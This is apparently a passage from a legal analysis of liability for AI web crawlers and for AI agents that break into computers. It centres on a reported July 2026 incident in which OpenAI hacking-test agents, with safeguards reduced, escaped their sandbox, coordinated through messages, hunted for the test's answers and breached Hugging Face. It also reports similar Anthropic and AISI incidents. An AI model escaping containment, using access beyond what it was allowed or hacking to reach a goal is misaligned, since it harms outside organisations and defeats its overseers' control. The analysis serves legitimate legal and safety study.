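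The measure has to control access. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to leave certain pages alone. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its crawler to ignore the file. Judge Stein dismissed the claim because a crawler can disregard the request, and he compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

Reddit could cite a better technical barrier in its suit against SerpApi, which sells scraping tools, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Reddit alleges that they got past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots, to take Reddit posts from Google's search results. A federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case proceed on 31 July 2026 (Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

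Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that a New York judge rejected the defendants' argument that nothing can control access to pages that any human can read. The judge compared SearchGuard, Google's system, to a facial-recognition lock that opens a front door for residents but not for strangers. Reddit could sue even though Google had built the system, because Reddit alleged that its licensing agreement required protection against unauthorised access. Google's own suit against SerpApi had failed in California for lack of that sort of detail. The New York judge also found it plausible that Reddit had lost money, since Perplexity had no reason to buy a licence while it could get the posts through SerpApi.

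The New York court held that copyright law pre-empted Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. It found that getting around SearchGuard did not supply the extra element, beyond copying, that the claims needed to survive. Four months earlier, Judge Thompson had found such an element in both kinds of claim. Until appeals courts settle the matter, the same facts can support a claim in one court but not in another.

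Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) objects that companies are restricting access to the web and charging for it. The objection has some merit, because a ban on bypassing bot detection would apply to crawlers run by academics and web archives as well as to Perplexity's. American appeals courts also disagree on whether the plaintiff must show any link to copyright infringement. If no link is necessary, a website could charge for automated reading that copyright law would allow.

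### Who pays for the crawlers' traffic?

Crawlers also impose a cost on the host, regardless of who owns the text. Every page they request uses bandwidth and computing power that the crawler's operator does not pay for.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used to serve images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting files. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps ready on servers near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres. The 65 per cent covers all bots, including those of search engines, so AI developers are responsible for only part of it.

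AI crawlers can cost smaller hosts thousands of dollars. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. After Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic fell by about three-quarters, which it expected to save around $1,500 a month.

What a host spends on extra servers to handle crawlers is a real external cost, unlike an illustrator's lost commissions, because nobody else gains from it. Crawler operators can often avoid imposing this cost cheaply, by slowing down or not fetching the same file twice, and Wikimedia already offers its text as a bulk download.

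| Claim | What the host must show | Does it cover the traffic bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying of protected work that the host owns | No, it compensates for the copying |
| CFAA | Access past a closed gate and $5,000 of loss | Rarely, because the pages are public |
| Contract | The crawler's operator accepted the terms | Yes, if the terms limit crawling |
| Trespass to chattels | Real harm to the servers or their working | Yes, if the crawler caused that harm |
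| Circumvention | A bypassed lock on copyrighted works | Only indirectly, through a fixed sum per act |

Trespass to chattels fits best because the complaint is about the servers. A host whose site crashes can meet the *Hamidi* test. A host that prevents a crash by buying extra capacity has a weaker case, even though that expense is also a harm.

Proving who caused a crash is also difficult. Suppose a site can handle 1,000 requests a second, its human readers make 700, and ten crawlers make 40 each. The total is 1,100 and the site fails. Without any one crawler, the total would still be 1,060, so each operator can argue that its crawler made no difference. Courts have sometimes held polluters jointly responsible in similar situations, but the host would first have to identify the operators, and some operators disguise their crawlers as ordinary browsers.

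*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) suggests a way to deal with the combined load of many crawlers. A price-comparison site was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53 per cent of the load on the relevant servers. A federal judge ordered it to stop, partly because other companies would otherwise do the same and together could overwhelm the site. *Hamidi* later put more weight on actual or threatened impairment, but a host already facing dozens of crawlers doesn't have to speculate about whether others will follow.

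An injunction would stop an identified crawler but wouldn't compensate the host for past traffic. Damages are usually too small to justify a lawsuit. A host that spent $5,000 on one crawler's downloads would spend many times that on suing, and a class action would have to combine claims from hosts with different servers, terms and visitors.

So most hosts protect themselves by limiting how fast a visitor can request pages, or by making each browser solve a small puzzle before letting it in. These measures take staff time and slow down human readers, but they can also serve as the technical lock that a circumvention claim requires. Large hosts can bargain instead. Wikimedia sells companies a faster, more reliable feed of its content, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among its customers. A volunteer who hosts a small software archive has little to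 sell such companies, and usually can't tell which one to approach.

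## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the private systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. American hacking law mostly targets people who intend to break in, so it may not make OpenAI pay for the damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an environment without direct internet access, but the agents got out through a flaw in the software that supplied their code packages. They then looked for the test's answers online, inferred that Hugging Face might have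 them, and broke in.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

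According to a law firm's summary, the break-in lasted under two days. Hugging Face, which had the logs, later put it at roughly two and a half days in a timeline quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, a period that begins before the agents got in.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, called in law enforcement and published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity in OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

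OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff, who traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages and using the package software as a route through the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage of the package software. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again a day later.

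OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three break-ins at outside organisations (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator, which had left the models connected to the internet (Axios, *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026). Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed. In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

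### Who accessed the computer?

A plaintiff suing under the main hacking provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorization and obtained information, and that the loss was at least $5,000. Hugging Face plainly had not authorized anyone to use stolen credentials on its servers, and the agents took information. The remaining questions are who accessed the servers and whether they did so intentionally.

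In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to an AI agent, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for its user. It takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store. Amazon could have blocked the agent if it had identified itself, but Perplexity did not make it do so. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

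The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court looked at who had used it to enter Amazon's computers and concluded that the user had. The browser on the user's own machine exchanged pages with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. The servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but that did not by itself amount to entry. EFF, a digital-rights group, had argued for this reading in a brief.

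The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit under the CFAA, because the same words define the crime. Smith worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case continues in the trial court because the appeal concerned only the temporary order. Smith did not decide whether a company could control an agent closely enough to be the one who gains entry, or whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

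In a comment published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's provider does for its users. At some point, not yet defined, the law would treat the provider as the one acting. He also asks what the ruling means for those users, because Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service and sue customers who use them.

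OpenAI's test had no outside user to whom a court could attribute the access. OpenAI set the task, supplied the models and ran the agents on its own computers. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI was its user. The agents sent many of their commands through other companies' services, but a human hacker who does the same still gains access. So although the ruling helped Perplexity, it probably makes it harder for a developer to deny that it accessed a computer its agents broke into during an internal test. Many commercial agents fall between these cases, because a customer gives the order but the agent runs on the developer's servers.

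### Whose intention counts?

Even if OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers, it violated the CFAA only if it did so intentionally. According to Stockopedia, one of the judges at the June hearing in the Amazon case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

The legal news site Above the Law applied the elements of the crime to the incident soon after it became public. According to Laurie Voss, a software developer who surveyed the legal commentary, the site treated the models as the ones with intent because they were deliberately trying to get into Hugging Face. Voss rejects this view in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026) because it comes close to making the model a legal person.

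The agents did leave what looks like evidence of intent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning, in which the agent noted that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. But relying on such evidence would lead to strange results. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models in some prompts that they were in a simulation. Those models might count as innocent even though their test was connected to the internet by mistake, while OpenAI's agents would count as guilty even though OpenAI had at least built a barrier. A developer could also reduce its liability by training models not to write down their doubts, which would make the models harder to monitor.

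Another approach would treat the agent like an employee. A company is ordinarily liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it forbade them. Gabriel Weil, whom Voss cites, gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles guests too roughly but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the first bouncer, since they were pursuing OpenAI's goal, though by means it had forbidden. But an agent is not a person or an employee, so Weil thinks this rule doesn't apply under current law.

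The remaining question is whether OpenAI's own staff had the intent that hacking law requires. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" as the state of mind required for the offense of obtaining information. The Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish mistaken, inadvertent or careless access. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into software inside a test, but there is no public evidence that anyone there intended them to enter another company's servers.

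Prosecutors who cannot prove knowledge can sometimes prove wilful blindness instead, meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, suggests this could matter when a company gives an agent powerful hacking abilities and avoids asking how it gets results. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI investigated its June alert but underestimated the danger, which looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness. Wilful blindness is also a substitute for knowledge, and a court might not accept it in place of intention.

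The company's knowledge was also spread among different employees. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen signs of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew to decide what the company knew. Courts have been much less willing to establish a company's intent that way.

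### Reckless damage

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think existing law could still apply to OpenAI. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a part of the CFAA that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company may have been reckless, meaning it consciously disregarded a serious risk, if it told a very capable model to exploit software, switched off its safeguards and left it some connection to the outside.

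The recklessness provision is the second of three on damage. The first covers someone who knowingly sends code or commands and intentionally causes damage. The third covers someone who intentionally gains access and causes damage and loss, even if they weren't reckless. "Damage" means impairing data or a system, or making it unavailable, so just copying a file doesn't count. Hugging Face rebuilt the servers that the agents had compromised, which is better evidence of damage than the copying.

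Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program in 1988 that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and research centres across the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage and had not directed the program after releasing it.

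*Morris* shows that a person can be guilty of what a program does without further instructions. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, and the court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended this access, though not the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to keep its agents inside the test. Another of the firm's cases, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limitation. A judge let a car owner sue over a faulty remote update. Porsche hadn't meant the update to cause harm, but it had meant to send it to the car.

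Voss concludes that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone", because even the CFAA's rules on careless damage require intentional access. The provision on sending harmful code requires intentional damage, so it does not help Hugging Face either. Techdirt reports that commentators generally think the two companies probably did not violate the CFAA, because no human decided to break in.

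Voss has the better reading of the text. The recklessness argument works only if a court treats starting the test as intentional access to whatever systems the agents later entered, and the rule of lenity would count against that. The argument would be much stronger if a company learned that its agents were inside someone else's system and let them continue.

### The same break-in with three different instructions

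Alston & Bird describes three scenarios in which liability depends heavily on the user's state of mind. Suppose a shop's AI agent enters a supplier's server, and the supplier spends $40,000 investigating and repairing the server.

| Scenario | Example of the shop's instruction | Did the shop intend the access? | Likely result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders a break-in | Get into the supplier's server and copy its price list | Yes | Liable |
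| The user gives a vague order | Find out what the supplier charges our rivals | Perhaps, if the shop expected hacking or chose not to ask | Uncertain |
| The agent does something unexpected | Test our own website for weaknesses | Probably not | Probably not liable |

The supplier loses $40,000 in every case, so to an economist the external cost is the same. A law that makes the shop pay only in the first case gives it little reason to limit what its agent can do in the third. Distinguishing between the cases makes more sense for criminal punishment, because few people would want to imprison a shopkeeper for testing her own website.

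OpenAI's case is closest to the third scenario, but Alston & Bird say their analysis of that scenario assumes there were no similar incidents before, and that disabled safeguards or ignored warnings could change the result. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards and received warnings. Those facts would make it easier to show that the company should have foreseen a break-in, but they would not show that it wanted one.

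### What the victim could recover

If Hugging Face could prove intentional access, it could easily meet the $5,000 threshold. The CFAA counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost because a service was interrupted. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, replaced credentials and rebuilt servers. In the Amazon case, the trial judge even counted the hours employees spent developing tools to block Perplexity's agent. The appeals court did not decide whether that was right.

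The statute covers less of the harm from copying. Suppose Hugging Face spent $2 million on cleanup, and the private code was worth $3 million to a competitor. The $2 million would count as a loss under the statute, but the $3 million probably would not. Hugging Face might have to bring a trade secret claim to recover the $3 million.

A company that qualifies to sue through the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic damages, though it can also ask for an injunction. The CFAA doesn't multiply damages to make up for intrusions that nobody detects, and two of Anthropic's three victims had not detected theirs.

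The CFAA also expressly excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim who argues that a developer carelessly built a dangerous agent therefore has to sue under ordinary tort law.

### Would a negligence claim work better?

A negligence claim would not require Hugging Face to prove intent, only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused Hugging Face's loss. California's AB 316 would stop OpenAI from defending itself merely by arguing that the agents had acted autonomously.

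The most obvious accusation is that OpenAI switched off its safeguards. In May, a paper co-written by OpenAI staff reported tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, on ExploitGym with the normal filters on. According to Voss, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2 per cent of runs, and it exploited nothing successfully in the rest. The same paper reported that GPT-5.5 had solved 90 of its 210 tasks by exploiting weaknesses other than the intended ones, so OpenAI had evidence that agents in this test looked for other ways in.

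OpenAI can reasonably answer that a test of a model's hacking ability is useless if a filter stops the model from trying. Voss mentions the comparison with a car maker that removes the brakes for a crash test. But a careful car maker also builds a wall around the test track and has someone watching. OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI could have used similar monitoring to alert staff without blocking the agents, which would have kept the test useful.

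A court could also ask whether OpenAI should have stopped the test after the early warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-week pause would have cost $1 million in delayed research and removed the risk entirely, and that a break-in would cost outsiders $5 million. If the chance of a break-in looked like 10 per cent on 27 June, the expected harm was $0.5 million, less than the cost of the pause, so under Hand's formula, continuing was not negligent. If OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over the package software raised the chance to 40 per cent, the expected harm was $2 million, and continuing was negligent. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about before resuming, so its lawyers would argue that the remaining risk was lower.

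Foreseeability is easier to prove here than in many chatbot suits. The agents were looking for ways to break into software, and OpenAI had isolated them because it recognised the danger of letting them out. Hugging Face doesn't need to show that OpenAI could have predicted which company the agents would attack.

The rule against compensating pure economic loss may be the harder problem, because Hugging Face mostly lost money and staff time. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court barred local businesses from recovering purely financial losses in negligence after a gas leak drove away their customers. Hugging Face has a better argument than those businesses because the agents entered and altered its own systems. It could argue that a compromised server is damaged property even if the hardware still works, but courts have not settled how far that argument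 goes for software and data.

A developer whose agent breaks into computers by accident, copies files and leaves the machines running could therefore owe nothing under either the CFAA or negligence law. The CFAA expressly covers the cost of investigating and repairing a computer, but only if the access was intentional. The victim could sue in negligence for careless access, but might not recover those costs. Trespass to chattels, the claim that hosts bring against crawlers, may not help the victim either, because it also requires intentional interference.

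OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, because the agents exploited flaws in its software and used credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet. In California, a jury can reduce damages by the victim's share of the blame. This gives companies a reason to fix their security weaknesses, in line with Coase's argument. OpenAI's argument is weaker for the flaws that nobody knew about until the agents found them.

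Weil would prefer to avoid these arguments by holding developers strictly liable, as the law does for blasting with explosives. No American court has applied that rule to testing an AI model.

### Why Hugging Face may not sue

According to Voss, Weil points out that the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit are missing, because OpenAI identified itself, publicly described its reduced safeguards and has plenty of money. Voss adds that Hugging Face doesn't want to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that provides its models for cyber defence, and OpenAI's announcement quotes Delangue thanking it for the collaboration.

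Hugging Face may be sensible not to sue. OpenAI is one of its customers, and the two companies need to cooperate on security. A lawsuit would cost money and require Hugging Face to reveal more about its own weaknesses, and it might recover only the cost of the clean-up. If OpenAI's help is worth more to Hugging Face than a court award would be, the two have in effect settled without a formal claim. Hugging Face can still change its mind, since the CFAA generally gives victims two years to sue.

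The private bargain does not account for everyone the next accident might hurt. A judgment against OpenAI would warn other developers and help later victims show what reasonable care requires, but Hugging Face would pay the legal costs of winning it. Other victims may have lost too little to justify suing. OpenAI said in July that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. The owner of one of these accounts might have lost a few hours replacing a password.

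Liability could also discourage disclosure. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its AI agents and told the public what it found, which gave possible plaintiffs evidence they would not otherwise have had. A company that expects to pay for every incident it reveals has a reason not to look very hard. Stronger duties to notify victims would reduce this problem by making it legally risky to hide a break-in.

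### What prosecutors can do

Prosecutors do not need Hugging Face's consent to bring charges. On 2 June, five weeks before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. As Cohen and colleagues report, it tells the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. It mentions people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use that data for a criminal purpose.

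Cohen and colleagues argue that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face more risk of prosecution. The executive order gives prosecutors a reason to spend time on such cases, but Alston & Bird note that it creates no new claims and doesn't expand the CFAA. Nor can an executive order remove the CFAA's requirement that access be intentional. Voss reads the order as aimed at people who deploy agents deliberately, and its wording fits deliberate deployment better than an accident during a test.

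Voss compares the incident with a 2018 case in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, but prosecutors declined to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. OpenAI's agents had no equivalent of that driver. Commentators quoted by Techdirt also think prosecutors would find it easier to act if an agent had disrupted critical infrastructure, and might be more willing to charge a Chinese developer than an American one.

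### Britain and Australia

A prosecutor would face similar difficulties under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits its basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function, intending to gain access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so the offence could cover an operator who wanted an agent to break into whatever it could reach. But a developer that believes its agent is confined to a test does not know that the agent is entering someone else's system.

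Another offence under the Act covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised. The Act gives victims no right to claim damages, so they have to rely on ordinary civil law. English negligence law, however, generally does not compensate pure economic loss.

A British case could involve a deployer instead of a developer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no resulting harm. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warns against equating this incident with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because the controls failed in different ways. Those differences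 would matter a great deal in a negligence suit, because a tester that deliberately connects an agent to the internet has more reason to watch it closely than one that has tried to cut it off.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person likewise commits a hacking offence only if they intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Unless someone at OpenAI knew at the time what its agent was doing to the Medicare portal, that offence would be difficult to prove. The Australian government could still sue for negligence, but if the direct effects were as minor as the prime minister said, it would have little loss to claim.

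## What can state enforcers do with unfair-practice and public nuisance law?

Hugging Face has shown no wish to sue OpenAI over the July break-in, and a hacking claim would require proof that OpenAI intended the break-in. A state government can often avoid both problems. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and its law of public nuisance, which lets officials stop unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. He can use either law even if no victim wants to sue, and he generally does not have to prove that anyone meant to break into a computer.

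### What the UCL forbids

The UCL covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a plaintiff has to prove only one of the three.

A practice is unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if it violates some other law. Lawyers say the UCL "borrows" the other law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a violation even if the original statute gives nobody that right. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, for example, the California Attorney General accuses a group of violating the UCL and two sections of the Civil Code by distributing computer code for 3D-printed guns. A UCL claim must still meet the borrowed law's conditions, so a claim based on a hacking statute needs proof of the state of mind that statute requires.

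The UCL covers "unfair" conduct even when no specific law forbids it. California's appeals courts disagree about how to test for unfairness when the victims are consumers. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, much as in Hand's formula. Others require the conduct to go against a policy that the legislature has already adopted, and a few use the federal test for unfairness.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. This is much easier to prove than ordinary fraud because the state does not have to show that anyone believed the statement or lost money because of it. By early 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had warned AI companies that he would apply the UCL to them. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) quotes a description of the law as covering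 "new, creative, and cutting-edge forms" of misconduct.

### Why private plaintiffs get little from it

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. Voters ended that with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. Even then, she cannot recover damages, but the court can order the company to stop the practice and give back what it took from her.

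*Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) shows how little restitution under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) offers an outsider. A sales agent would have earned more than $30 million in commission if its client had won a contract to supply South Korea with radar, and it alleged that a rival won by bribing officials. California's Supreme Court held that the agent could not use the UCL to claim the rival's profits because that money had never belonged to the agent. Hugging Face would have a similar problem because the money it spent on forensic specialists after the break-in never went to OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot return it.

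A ChatGPT subscriber who signed up because of a false safety claim could at least ask for some of her fee back. The private remedy therefore helps a company's customers far more than the outsiders the company harms.

Private plaintiffs can still ask for an injunction. Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite the Hugging Face break-in and other episodes, including a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police, and argue that none of the companies can reliably control its systems. The nonprofits must also show a loss of their own. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). It held that a group can meet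 this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself.

The attorney general can sue without having lost anything. He can seek an injunction, the return of victims' money, disgorgement (since 2024) and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The penalty matters most when the victims are outsiders, because it does not depend on whether the company received anything from them.

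### The federal counterpart

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices across the country. Under the definition that Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
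3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The first and third conditions together resemble Hand's test, and the second reflects Coase's point about victims who could have avoided the damage.

A company can act unfairly even when someone else does the damage. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers had stolen card details from hundreds of thousands of hotel guests. A federal appeals court held that the FTC could treat the hotel company's weak security as an unfair practice. By the same reasoning, the FTC could argue that a developer acts unfairly if it tests hacking agents behind a weak barrier and the agents expose people's data.

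The FTC's most distinctive remedy in AI cases is an order to delete a model. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and required the company to delete the resulting algorithms along with the pictures. It obtained similar terms in 2022 from the maker of a weight-loss app for children and in 2023 from Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose cameras had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves.

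Deletion works like disgorgement, since the company loses what it gained by the wrong. But that loss doesn't depend on how much harm the model did. If a model did $1 million of harm, deleting it would cost the developer 500 times the damage if the model cost $500 million to train, but only a twentieth of the damage if it cost $50,000. The remedy also suits cases about wrongly obtained data better than cases about unsafe testing, where the developer may have built the model lawfully and then run it carelessly.

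The FTC had become more cautious by the end of 2025. That December, it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration had told it to review orders that might burden AI innovation. The commission no longer accepted that a tool is unfair merely because someone might misuse it. But in September 2025 it had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

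The FTC also has limited power to make companies pay. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court stopped it from using its main method of recovering victims' money in court. State attorneys general can use their own laws to fine companies for a first violation and to recover victims' money in court.

### California's case against OpenAI

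California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its precautions and testing dangerous models carelessly. No court has ruled on these allegations.

He alleges that OpenAI deceived people by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models well and tested them in environments they could not escape, while it broke its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that when the company tests experimental models, it removes protections that it builds into its public products. In the weeks before the break-in, he says, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI's account of the warnings its staff received in May and June supports part of this.

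Bonta also says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not necessarily all break-ins at other companies, because agents can escape their operator's control without entering anyone else's computer. For example, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

A third complaint is that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

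Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and return money that people and organisations lost, and to make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

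OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards.

Being singled out is rarely a legal defence. The stronger objection is that if OpenAI alone has to pay for safer tests, some work may move to competitors that test just as carelessly. But a ruling against OpenAI would also warn those competitors, and Bonta can sue them too.

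### Which other law did OpenAI break?

To win on the "unlawful" branch of the UCL, Bonta has to connect OpenAI's conduct to a violation of another law. The title page of his complaint cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The nuisance could count as that violation, because maintaining a public nuisance is a minor crime in California.

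Hacking law would be a weaker basis. California's computer-crime statute applies to people who knowingly access a system and take data without permission, so Bonta would face much the same difficulty as Hugging Face would under the federal statute.

The deception claim fits better under a newer law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the policies OpenAI allegedly broke are part of its published framework, breaking them could violate the Act. However, the Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI could argue that a statement about the containment of an ordinary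 hacking test does not concern a risk of that size.

Bonta can argue that the testing was unfair, or that the assurances were fraudulent in the UCL's broad sense, without relying on the "unlawful" branch. The fraud argument is probably the easiest to prove, but it penalizes a company for what it said about a danger. If two developers ran equally reckless tests, only the one that had boasted about its safeguards would owe a penalty. Used alone, the fraud argument would encourage companies to say less about safety, although the transparency law limits how much the largest ones can withhold.

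### Florida and the other states

Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the break-in. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including violations of the state's unfair-practice statute, public nuisance, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida wants damages, disgorgement and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum.

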